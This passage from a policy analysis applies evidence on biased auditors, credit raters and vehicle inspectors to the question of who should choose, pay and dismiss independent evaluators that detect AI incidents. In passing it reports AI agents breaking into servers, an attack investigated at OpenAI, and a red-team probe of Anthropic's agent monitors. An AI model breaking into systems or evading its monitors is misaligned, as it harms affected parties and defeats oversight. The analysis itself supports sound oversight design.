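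Some of the gap might have appeared even with honest auditors, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run more cleanly on those days, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But plants under the new system had the same advance notice, and their gap was far smaller.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement. This result also means that a detector's good record under one arrangement is weak evidence of how it would behave under another.

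Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small excesses severely, but threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

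The 80% fall in false reports followed simultaneous changes to how auditors were selected, who paid them, how much they were paid and how their work was checked. It was also measured in the last season, when the bonus was in force, so it can't be attributed to payment alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would look for lenient ones. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep reporting as before, or pass some of it back to the plant.

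Two results hint at the effects of the new system's separate parts. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other plants, presumably because they expected more checks. The first result relies on a comparison over time, so something else could have influenced it, and Duflo and colleagues call the second tentative. Together, the results suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy matter regardless of who provides the money.

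The main result has two further weaknesses. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and adjusting for the differences between these plants and the rest reduces the fall in false reports from 23 points to 19. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have learned to collude over a longer period.

### Credit ratings before and after a change of payer

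A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In the early 1970s, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of company bonds, while its competitor Moody's already charged the companies that issued them. S&P switched to charging issuers in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, and rose to match Moody's once issuers paid.

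In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected the other bonds too.

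The study isolates the effect of payment unusually well for one without random assignment, because Moody's ratings serve as a benchmark for each bond. But it covers only one switch by one agency, half a century ago. We also can't tell from it whether the higher ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying.

In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. This supports the accountants' worry about familiarity, although companies that stay with an agency for years may differ from others in ways missing from the data.

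Ownership seems to matter, not just fees. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which the two firms had important holdings. The difference grew with the size and duration of the holdings.

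Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives do. Its evidence includes the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, where higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This suggests the ratings had some value, but ratings can be in the right order and still be too high. If an agency moved every bond up one category, the safest bonds would still have the highest ratings, but investors who relied on those ratings would take more risk than they intended.

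Having investors pay for credit ratings does not remove the bias either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn a high return without holding the extra capital. Changing who pays an observer may therefore only change whom the bias favours. For example, an AI evaluator paid by insurers might be quick to blame an incident on a customer's negligence if that spared the insurers a claim.

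### Vehicle tests and customers who can leave

In New York State, car owners pay private garages to test their vehicles' emissions. The government fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by making the test easier to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 and found that a customer whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

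Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing its test by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%. This small effect is equivalent to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Three findings suggest that competition caused the increase. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and new garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

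This study is observational, and garages in crowded districts may differ from isolated ones even after adjusting for the cars they test. Chile allows a stronger comparison because its government decides when a new competitor enters a local market. The working paper *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about five points from 90%, so existing stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

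The two results need not conflict, because they measure different changes. Most New York garages already had competitors, while the effect in Chile was largest where a station had previously had none. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they found almost no effect there either, despite other signs of misreporting in Chile. A small effect from one more competitor can therefore mean that nearly everyone is already lenient.

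The Chilean study also helps to separate the effect of being paid by drivers from the effect of being chosen by them. Drivers paid the station both before and after the competitor arrived, but leniency rose sharply once they could take their cars somewhere else. A testing firm that a developer pays but cannot easily replace may be freer to report bad news than one with many competitors. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single operator, though a sole AI evaluator might become careless or too friendly with the developers it inspects.

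Tightening a standard gives inspectors another chance to be lenient. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state lowered its limit on vehicle emissions. Over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. Drivers could not have repaired so many cars that quickly, so inspectors were probably adjusting the results to fit the new limit. A stricter definition of a reportable AI incident could have a similar effect if a detector with commercial ties to the developer decides whether each event meets it.

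### Factory audits and honest bias

Payment is one of several influences on what inspectors of working conditions report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, or when the audit team had less training or experience.

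These arrangements were not assigned at random. Better-run factories might have been more willing to pay for their own audits, in which case some of the difference would reflect better conditions. Without repeat inspections, researchers can't tell whether a factory had few violations or the auditor overlooked some.

An auditor can also overlook problems without meaning to. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in the laboratory by asking people to value a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. Those acting for the seller gave higher values. The difference persisted in their private judgements, even though they could earn money for being accurate, so they seem to have believed their own biased estimates.

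If that is right, a bonus for accuracy cannot remove all of the bias, because people who think they are already accurate see nothing to correct. Yet auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful under a system that included such a bonus. The two findings are consistent if the auditors mostly knew that their numbers were false, since they could easily stop skipping measurements and writing down legal values. An observer who has sincerely misjudged an ambiguous case needs a second opinion from someone without the same tie.

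Detecting AI incidents involves both kinds of error. Checking whether a model contacted an outside server is close to taking a measurement, so a false answer would usually be a lie or a failure to look. Deciding whether the model exceeded its authority or merely interpreted its instructions loosely takes judgement. The laboratory result is most relevant to such judgements, although its participants had little at stake, no professional training and no licence to protect.

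### Reputation and liability

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that larger fees made auditors more lenient. The study looked at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients have strong reasons to resist these warnings, which can frighten off lenders and customers. Among financially distressed American companies, auditors who earned more from consulting for a client were no less likely to issue a warning. Audit fees made no difference either.

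DeFond and colleagues argue that auditors had more to lose from a damaged reputation or a lawsuit than from an angry client. This explanation is especially plausible for going-concern warnings, because everyone can see whether a collapsed company's auditor had issued one, and shareholders who lost money have the motive and the means to sue.

The study is limited evidence that payment is harmless. All the auditors were paid by the companies they audited, so it compares larger fees with smaller ones and cannot show what an auditor paid by someone else would have done. Fees were also not assigned at random. A client in complicated trouble may need more consulting and also be more likely to deserve a warning, which could hide any tendency for higher fees to discourage warnings. Auditors might also be strict about the one decision that outsiders will later check but lenient about less visible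 ones.

The other studies suggest that penalties do not always work. New York revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109 in 2010 alone, and Chilean stations could lose the right to operate, yet misreporting continued in both places. In Gujarat, the regulator's power to strike off dishonest auditors had little effect before the back-checks began, probably because nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements.

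Reputation can also reward leniency. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before a new competitor opened, when existing stations already knew it was coming. Barahona and colleagues interpret this as stations building a reputation for easy passes. In Gujarat, however, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Perhaps some plants wanted reliable information, or expected the regulator to trust a respected auditor, while drivers in Chile mostly wanted the certificate.

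If the developers who hire AI testing firms resemble the Chilean drivers, the concern for reputation that DeAngelo relied on will not make those firms report more incidents. The threat of lawsuits could push them to report more, but a victim who never learns that an AI system caused the damage will not sue the firm that kept quiet about it.

### Telling people about the tie

If removing a commercial tie is too costly, the detector can at least disclose it so that readers can allow for any bias. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave people worse off.

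In one experiment, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had looked at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version, the volunteers knew their adviser profited from high estimates.

Advisers with this conflict gave higher figures when it was disclosed than when it was secret. The volunteers discounted the advice too little, so their estimates became less accurate and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

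Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, reported that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and many avoided it when they would have had to disclose it. The original volunteers could not punish anyone, and their advisers could not refuse the conflict.

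Experienced readers may also allow for commercial ties better than volunteers do. In Mählmann's study, investors paid less for bonds from companies with long rating relationships than the ratings alone would have justified, and gave the ratings less weight as the relationships lengthened. Bond investors make many such decisions and learn from their losses. The owner of a small company who reads that an evaluator with ties to the developer found no evidence of a break-in has no comparable experience, and she cannot tell from a sentence about free computing credits how far to discount that finding.

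Disclosure is still useful because journalists, regulators and rival evaluators can use it to decide which findings to check. But it is a poor substitute for those checks for possible victims, who must decide whether to change passwords or shut down a server.

### Applying the results to AI incidents

No published study appears to have measured how much payment changes what AI evaluators report, or whether detectors with commercial ties to developers disclose fewer incidents than those without. The closest work relies on evidence from other industries. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when developers can shop around. Their evidence is the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't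 show how large the effect is in AI.

Other fields are a poor guide to the size of the effect because it varies so much among them. Auditors in Gujarat falsely cleared 29% of readings, while S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category when issuers began to pay. The difference may be partly because investors could check S&P's ratings against Moody's and against later defaults. AI testing firms are probably more like the Gujarat auditors than S&P in how easily they can be checked, because outsiders seldom see the logs, though like S&P they may have well-known names to protect.

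The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same people report differently under different arrangements. In Gujarat, firms did so while working under two systems at once, and in Chile, existing stations did so when a competitor arrived. There is no obvious reason to expect AI evaluators to be different. Choosing evaluators for their integrity is sensible, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the developer's power to choose and dismiss them would still affect what they report.

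The evidence on who chooses the observer also seems more relevant to AI than the evidence only on who pays. A developer that pays into a pool but still picks its evaluator keeps much of its influence. Having the developer pay a fixed price to an evaluator chosen by someone else might remove more of that influence. None of these studies compared the two arrangements, so this is an inference.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Hundreds of plants there needed audits, and the 42 audit firms in the first year could all take the same kinds of samples with standard equipment. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and an evaluator who is good at testing an AI system's hacking skill may not know how to read a developer's internal logs.

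Observations of AI incidents are also hard to repeat. A second team can take a similar reading from a plant's chimney ten days later, but an AI agent may break into a server once and never behave the same way again. A back-check on incident detection therefore has to use saved logs and transcripts. If the developer or the detector decides what to save, the second observer will miss the same things as the first.

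The studies also mostly measure false answers to direct questions. The auditor in Gujarat had to enter a figure for each pollutant, and the garage had to pass or fail each car. A detector of AI incidents often has to report something nobody asked about. Keeping quiet is practically and morally easier than writing down a false number, so payment could affect incident reports more than these studies suggest. But a victim or a journalist may reveal the facts anyway, which would reduce the effect.

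Better reports may not improve developers' behavior. Pollution in Gujarat fell mainly at the plants that faced serious penalties once the regulator knew how much they polluted. An honest incident report can help a victim repair the damage straight away, but it gives a developer much less reason to change its practices if no authority, court or customer responds.

Researchers could measure the effect directly, at fairly low cost, by giving evaluators the same logs, some containing a known incident, and telling a randomly chosen half that the developer will decide who gets the next contract. Comparing how many incidents each group recorded, and how many it proposed to disclose to the affected party, would show how much the prospect of repeat business changes each step.

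## Choosing who selects and pays the detector

The Gujarat experiment could not separate the effect of who chose the auditors from the effect of who paid them. Anyone arranging an AI evaluation has to decide who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and who can dismiss it, including by letting its contract lapse or cutting off its access.

Different parties can select and pay the detector, and Kalkar and colleagues describe institutions that divide these powers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer, while the firm pays. Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent to ending one early. Meta therefore pays the members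 but cannot dismiss them, though the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped adding to the trust.

| Arrangement | Who picks the detector | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator's own funds | The developer, by granting access | Donors | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| Pooled fund | A separate body | Developers jointly | The separate body |
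| Levy for a regulator or public institute | The government | Developers, under a legal duty | The government |
| Registry with a lottery | Chance | A pool, a levy or a fixed fee | Whoever keeps the registry |

Victims and most customers are missing from the table because nobody appoints them to look for incidents.

### Direct payment as a temporary measure

Anthropic holds all three powers over Accenture's embedded evaluators. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic defends direct payment by citing the "importance and urgency of this work". In the long term, the company prefers pooled or government funding, a position that the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces to a policy framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

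There is a good case for starting now with direct contracts, because two companies can sign one in weeks, while a pool needs rules, a governing body and agreement among competitors, and a levy needs a law. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also urge developers to begin hosting evaluators immediately. They cite a March 2026 trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR takes no fees from developers, so the trial is better evidence for moving quickly than for direct payment.

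The main objection is still that a developer can reward a lenient detector with the next contract. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. No embedded evaluator could meet the operational requirement if it were read literally, since all of them need the developer's offices, hardware and permission. Anthropic presumably means that the evaluator's organisation should be able to survive without the arrangement. Accenture certainly could, although the loss might do more harm to its Faculty unit.

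Temporary arrangements also tend to last. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest over five years, which is long enough for direct payment to become normal. A contract that ended on a fixed date, or when a pooled fund opened, would make it easier to hold Anthropic to its long-term aim.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) allows a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the developer does not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie payment to its findings. The ban on other business covers frontier AI companies in general, so a large contract with OpenAI could disqualify a firm from assessing Anthropic.

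The letter leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. To guard against dismissal, it calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that evaluators can count on even after they reach unflattering conclusions. A one-year contract with a fixed fee would meet the condition on payment but not the one on dismissal, because the developer could let the contract lapse after a critical report. Paying several years' fees in advance would come closer.

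The signatories also want each developer to embed more than one organisation and let evaluators explain publicly where they disagree. Staying silent about an incident would then be riskier for an evaluator, since another might report it. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has similarly cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

Some signatories could benefit from these conditions, including the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, because their non-profits can avoid other business with developers more easily than a consultancy can. But everyone signed in a personal capacity, and university professors such as Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who have less to gain, signed too.

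### Whether strict rules leave enough experts

Robin Bloomfield told NPR that people with the right expertise have usually crossed paths with developers, which is a serious objection to strict conditions. Kalkar and colleagues favour strong independence rules, but they too describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. When evaluators are scarce, they may have to use less reliable methods. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and according to Charnock and colleagues, the scale of the incident forced the two groups to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

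Narrower rules can keep more experts available. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from assessing a company if they or an immediate relative directly hold its shares. Someone with Anthropic shares could still examine Google, although owning a competitor's shares might make them too harsh. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees usually cannot sell their shares until a certain period has passed. The rule would therefore exclude some people who left recently and would gladly sell.

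The shortage also justifies some roles better than others. For example, a former OpenAI engineer can explain a strange log entry to a team without deciding whether the team reports it.

Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, so whether Hugging Face could meet the Forum's condition on other business depends on whether Nvidia's chip sales count.

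### An evaluator with its own money

METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to removing only the developer's power over payment. Anthropic pays METR no fee, but it invited METR and can end its access. Gyges concludes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot remove its examiner because it dislikes a report, but Anthropic could remove METR for that reason. Doing so would attract damaging attention because Anthropic has publicly promised to host evaluators, but the prospect of that attention protects METR only if outsiders would learn that it had left and why.

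METR has published at least one finding that could have been awkward for Anthropic. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. However, Anthropic had invited the review, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. Publishing the report is some evidence of METR's independence, but reporting a break-in that Anthropic wanted to hide would be a much harder test.

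Critics object that METR's funders have links to Anthropic, but relying on donations has other drawbacks. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money unpredictable and too scarce to support evaluation on the necessary scale. Donors also influence which incidents get attention, and they may not pay anyone to look for cases where a government chatbot wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

### A pool that a separate body spends

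Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, roughly what large listed American companies pay for an audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, pick and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That could get the fund started sooner, but it would give developers an early say in its rules.

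Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay without choosing their evaluator or influencing the result. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign the work:

- Evaluators submit written plans as bids.
- The administrator compares prices only among bids that meet the technical, staffing and security requirements.
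- If several evaluators qualify, rotation or competition decides among them.
- The developer can object to an evaluator's documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a more lenient one.
- The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, and does not see the findings.

Evaluators would earn no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This would remove a reason to exaggerate, but it would rule out paying the most accurate evaluators more, which the Gujarat system did in its second year. Instead, reviews of each evaluator's past work would influence its future assignments.

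Incidents often fall outside the scope of a plan written in advance. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose setting aside a reserve for incident response, repeat tests and second opinions, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. An evaluator who noticed an odd network connection could then seek money to investigate it, which a fixed contract would not pay for.

Pooling developers' fees in a shared fund breaks the link between one developer's fee and one evaluator's report, but the industry still pays the evaluators as a group. Developers compete with one another, but a scandal that led to strict regulation could hurt them all, so they might jointly prefer a fund whose evaluators report few incidents. Pooling also doesn't give evaluators access to developers' systems, so without a contract or law that guarantees access, an evaluator chosen by the fund could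 see very little.

### A levy and a legal mandate

A levy prevents developers from leaving the pool when they dislike the results. Kalkar and colleagues model their levy partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Those companies and securities brokers must pay the board's fees or face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget and fees. The board is a model only for collecting money, because listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

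Drug regulation gives the state more control. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency itself decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. An AI equivalent would resemble UK AISI, but with the power to charge developers a compulsory fee and demand access.

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because developers hold the bargaining power. If the law only required developers to hire an evaluator, evaluators would still compete for developers' approval. Chile's vehicle inspections were compulsory, but stations still became more lenient when drivers could go to another station.

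Public control has drawbacks too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. A government might also prefer not to publicise its national AI companies' failures if it wants them to beat foreign ones. And if only a few companies pay the levy, a regulator may come to depend on their goodwill for information, though not for money.

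### Assignment by lot

Assigning evaluators by lottery has experimental support from Gujarat but few advocates in AI. Kalkar and colleagues prefer to match evaluators to the work. A lottery limited to evaluators who meet the requirements for a particular job would achieve much of that matching.

Under rotation, evaluators who know which developer comes next can start pleasing that developer early. A random draw would avoid this because nobody would know the assignment in advance. The administrator would still have to decide who is qualified, and a developer with influence over that decision could shape the result before the draw.

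### A pooled fund in numbers

Suppose five developers each pay 0.1% of their annual revenue into a fund. Each evaluation team costs $10 million a year, and the two largest developers need two teams each. These numbers are invented.

| Developer | Revenue | Contribution | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $60 million | 2 |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | 2 |
| C | $6 billion | $6 million | 1 |
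| D | $3 billion | $3 million | 1 |
| E | $1 billion | $1 million | 1 |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | 7 |

The fund spends $70 million on the seven teams and $10 million on administration, and puts $20 million into a reserve for investigating incidents.

Ten evaluators are qualified, and each can supply one team. Four have ties to A that rule them out, which leaves six. The administrator draws A's two teams first because A has the fewest eligible evaluators. Each of the six has a one in three chance of getting the work.

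Under a direct contract, an evaluator might have a 90% chance of renewal after a lenient report and a 40% chance after a critical one. Criticising A would then cost the evaluator an average of (0.9 − 0.4) × $10 million = $5 million. Under the lottery, the evaluator has a one in three chance of being selected next year whichever report it writes, so criticism costs it nothing as long as A cannot get it removed from the list.

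The example also shows how a strict rule could cause a shortage of evaluators. If any tie to any of the five developers disqualified an evaluator, perhaps only three of the ten would remain to fill seven places.

Suppose that A withdraws. The fund's income falls from $100 million to $40 million. It no longer needs A's two teams, but the other five teams, the administration and the reserve still cost $80 million. If the administrator spent nothing on the reserve, it would have $30 million for teams, enough for three of the five. To keep all five teams and the reserve, it would have to double the contribution rate to 0.2% of the remaining $40 billion, which would give B a reason to leave as well. In either case, the fund would have nobody inside the largest developer.

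If E left instead, the fund would lose $1 million and save $10 million. An administrator who looked only at the budget would be glad if E left, even though nobody would then be monitoring E.

The lottery protects the evaluators from A, but not the administrator. A supplies 60% of the fund's income, four times the 15% threshold in the accountants' rules for public interest entities. An administrator who feared that A would leave might avoid using the reserve to pay for an investigation of A.

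Equal contributions of $20 million would reduce the fund's dependence on A to 20%, but they would cost E 2% of its revenue and A only about 0.03%. Basing contributions on capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would charge more to a developer that spends heavily before it earns much, but the biggest spender could still dominate. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require advance payment, enforcement of unpaid bills and sufficient reserves. A voluntary fund could get part of that protection by collecting two years' contributions in advance.

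### What the law requires of an auditor

| Text | Status | Whom it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | A yearly audit by a competent auditor who is financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Organisations seeking state designation as independent verifiers | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
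| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors | Registration with the state by 2029 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to developers that sign it | Signatories | Model evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders |
| White House accord | Voluntary, from September 2026 | Six technology companies | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator |

The Illinois law goes furthest. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". "Retain" implies that the developer picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must also be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since a fee is a financial link, this phrase must allow some payment, and the authorities or the courts may have to decide how much. The audit covers compliance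 with the law's own safety requirements, which is a narrower task than searching for incidents.

NPR reported after the accord that no laws mandated third-party evaluation. Illinois had already passed its law, but the audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

California's SB 813 creates an official designation for verifiers but does not require developers to use a designated verifier. Registration under AB 1405 will let outsiders see who works as an AI auditor, but it does not assign auditors to developers. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, gives the state a more active role by letting officials select up to five verifiers for a pilot scheme. Companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which could encourage them to volunteer but might also lead them to look for the verifier most likely to pass them.

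Charnock and colleagues quote the EU code as requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The signatory has to arrange this, so the wording does not stop the developer from choosing the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie write that the code specifies when it requires an independent assessment.

In the White House accord, quoted by NPR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Kalkar and colleagues class the accord as self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. A company that breaks the pledge risks embarrassment, but the accord itself carries no legal penalty.

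### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's 2026 *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would limit whom a developer could hire, and the government could revoke a lax verifier's licence. Developers could still shop around among licensed verifiers unless the law also provided for verifiers to be assigned to them.

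Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on the safety of advanced models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also find it unclear what form any federal effort would take, and suggest that states may move faster.

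Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The blogger thezvi describes it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and that would override much state law. If a federal law like this overrode the Illinois audit duty before 2028, the strictest American requirement would disappear before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

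Developers can give up some of their power without waiting for Congress to act. A developer could pay several years' fees into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, and let trustees with no ties to the company draw the evaluator from a list of qualified candidates. Only the trustees could dismiss the evaluator. The developer would still control access to its own systems, so the trustees would need the right to announce publicly if it withdrew that access.

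## Setting the terms of access, publication and employment

The developer owns the computers, logs and offices, no matter who selects and pays the evaluator. Even an evaluator that independent trustees picked by lot can miss an incident because its contract does not let it open the relevant log, or can find an incident but be unable to publish it.

Developers have good reasons to want limits. They worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessment might uncover improprieties that harm a developer's reputation or create legal risks. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.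 An agreement has to protect the developer's secrets without helping it hide bad news.

The table gives a weak and a strong version of each clause. Several of the strong versions follow recommendations by Charnock and colleagues. The others are suggestions for closing gaps in terms that OpenAI and its evaluators have used.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer hands over what it considers relevant | The evaluator sees what employees doing similar work can see, and gets reasons for any refusal |
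| Time | A visit of a few days | Continuous access, or extra time while a serious question is open |
| Records | All notes and data stay with the developer | An outside custodian also keeps a sealed copy |
| Scope | Any change needs the developer's consent | The evaluator may follow any sign of an incident |
| Employees | Only people the developer picks may talk | Anyone may talk, and the developer may not punish them for it |
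| Text | The developer reports the findings in its own documents | The evaluator publishes its own report by a fixed date |
| Redactions | The developer may cut anything non-public, without a mark | The developer may cut only listed kinds of secret, and the evaluator marks each cut |
| Legal action | The agreement does not mention it | The developer promises not to sue over work done in good faith |
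| Ending | Either side may leave at any time without a reason | The developer may end the contract only for listed breaches, and the evaluator may say what happened |
| Rotation | The same people stay indefinitely | Individuals leave on a fixed schedule, a few at a time |
| Waiting period | Evaluators may not join a rival developer | Evaluators may not join the developer they assessed either |

### Access to systems and data

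After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to request data and wait for its staff to collect it.

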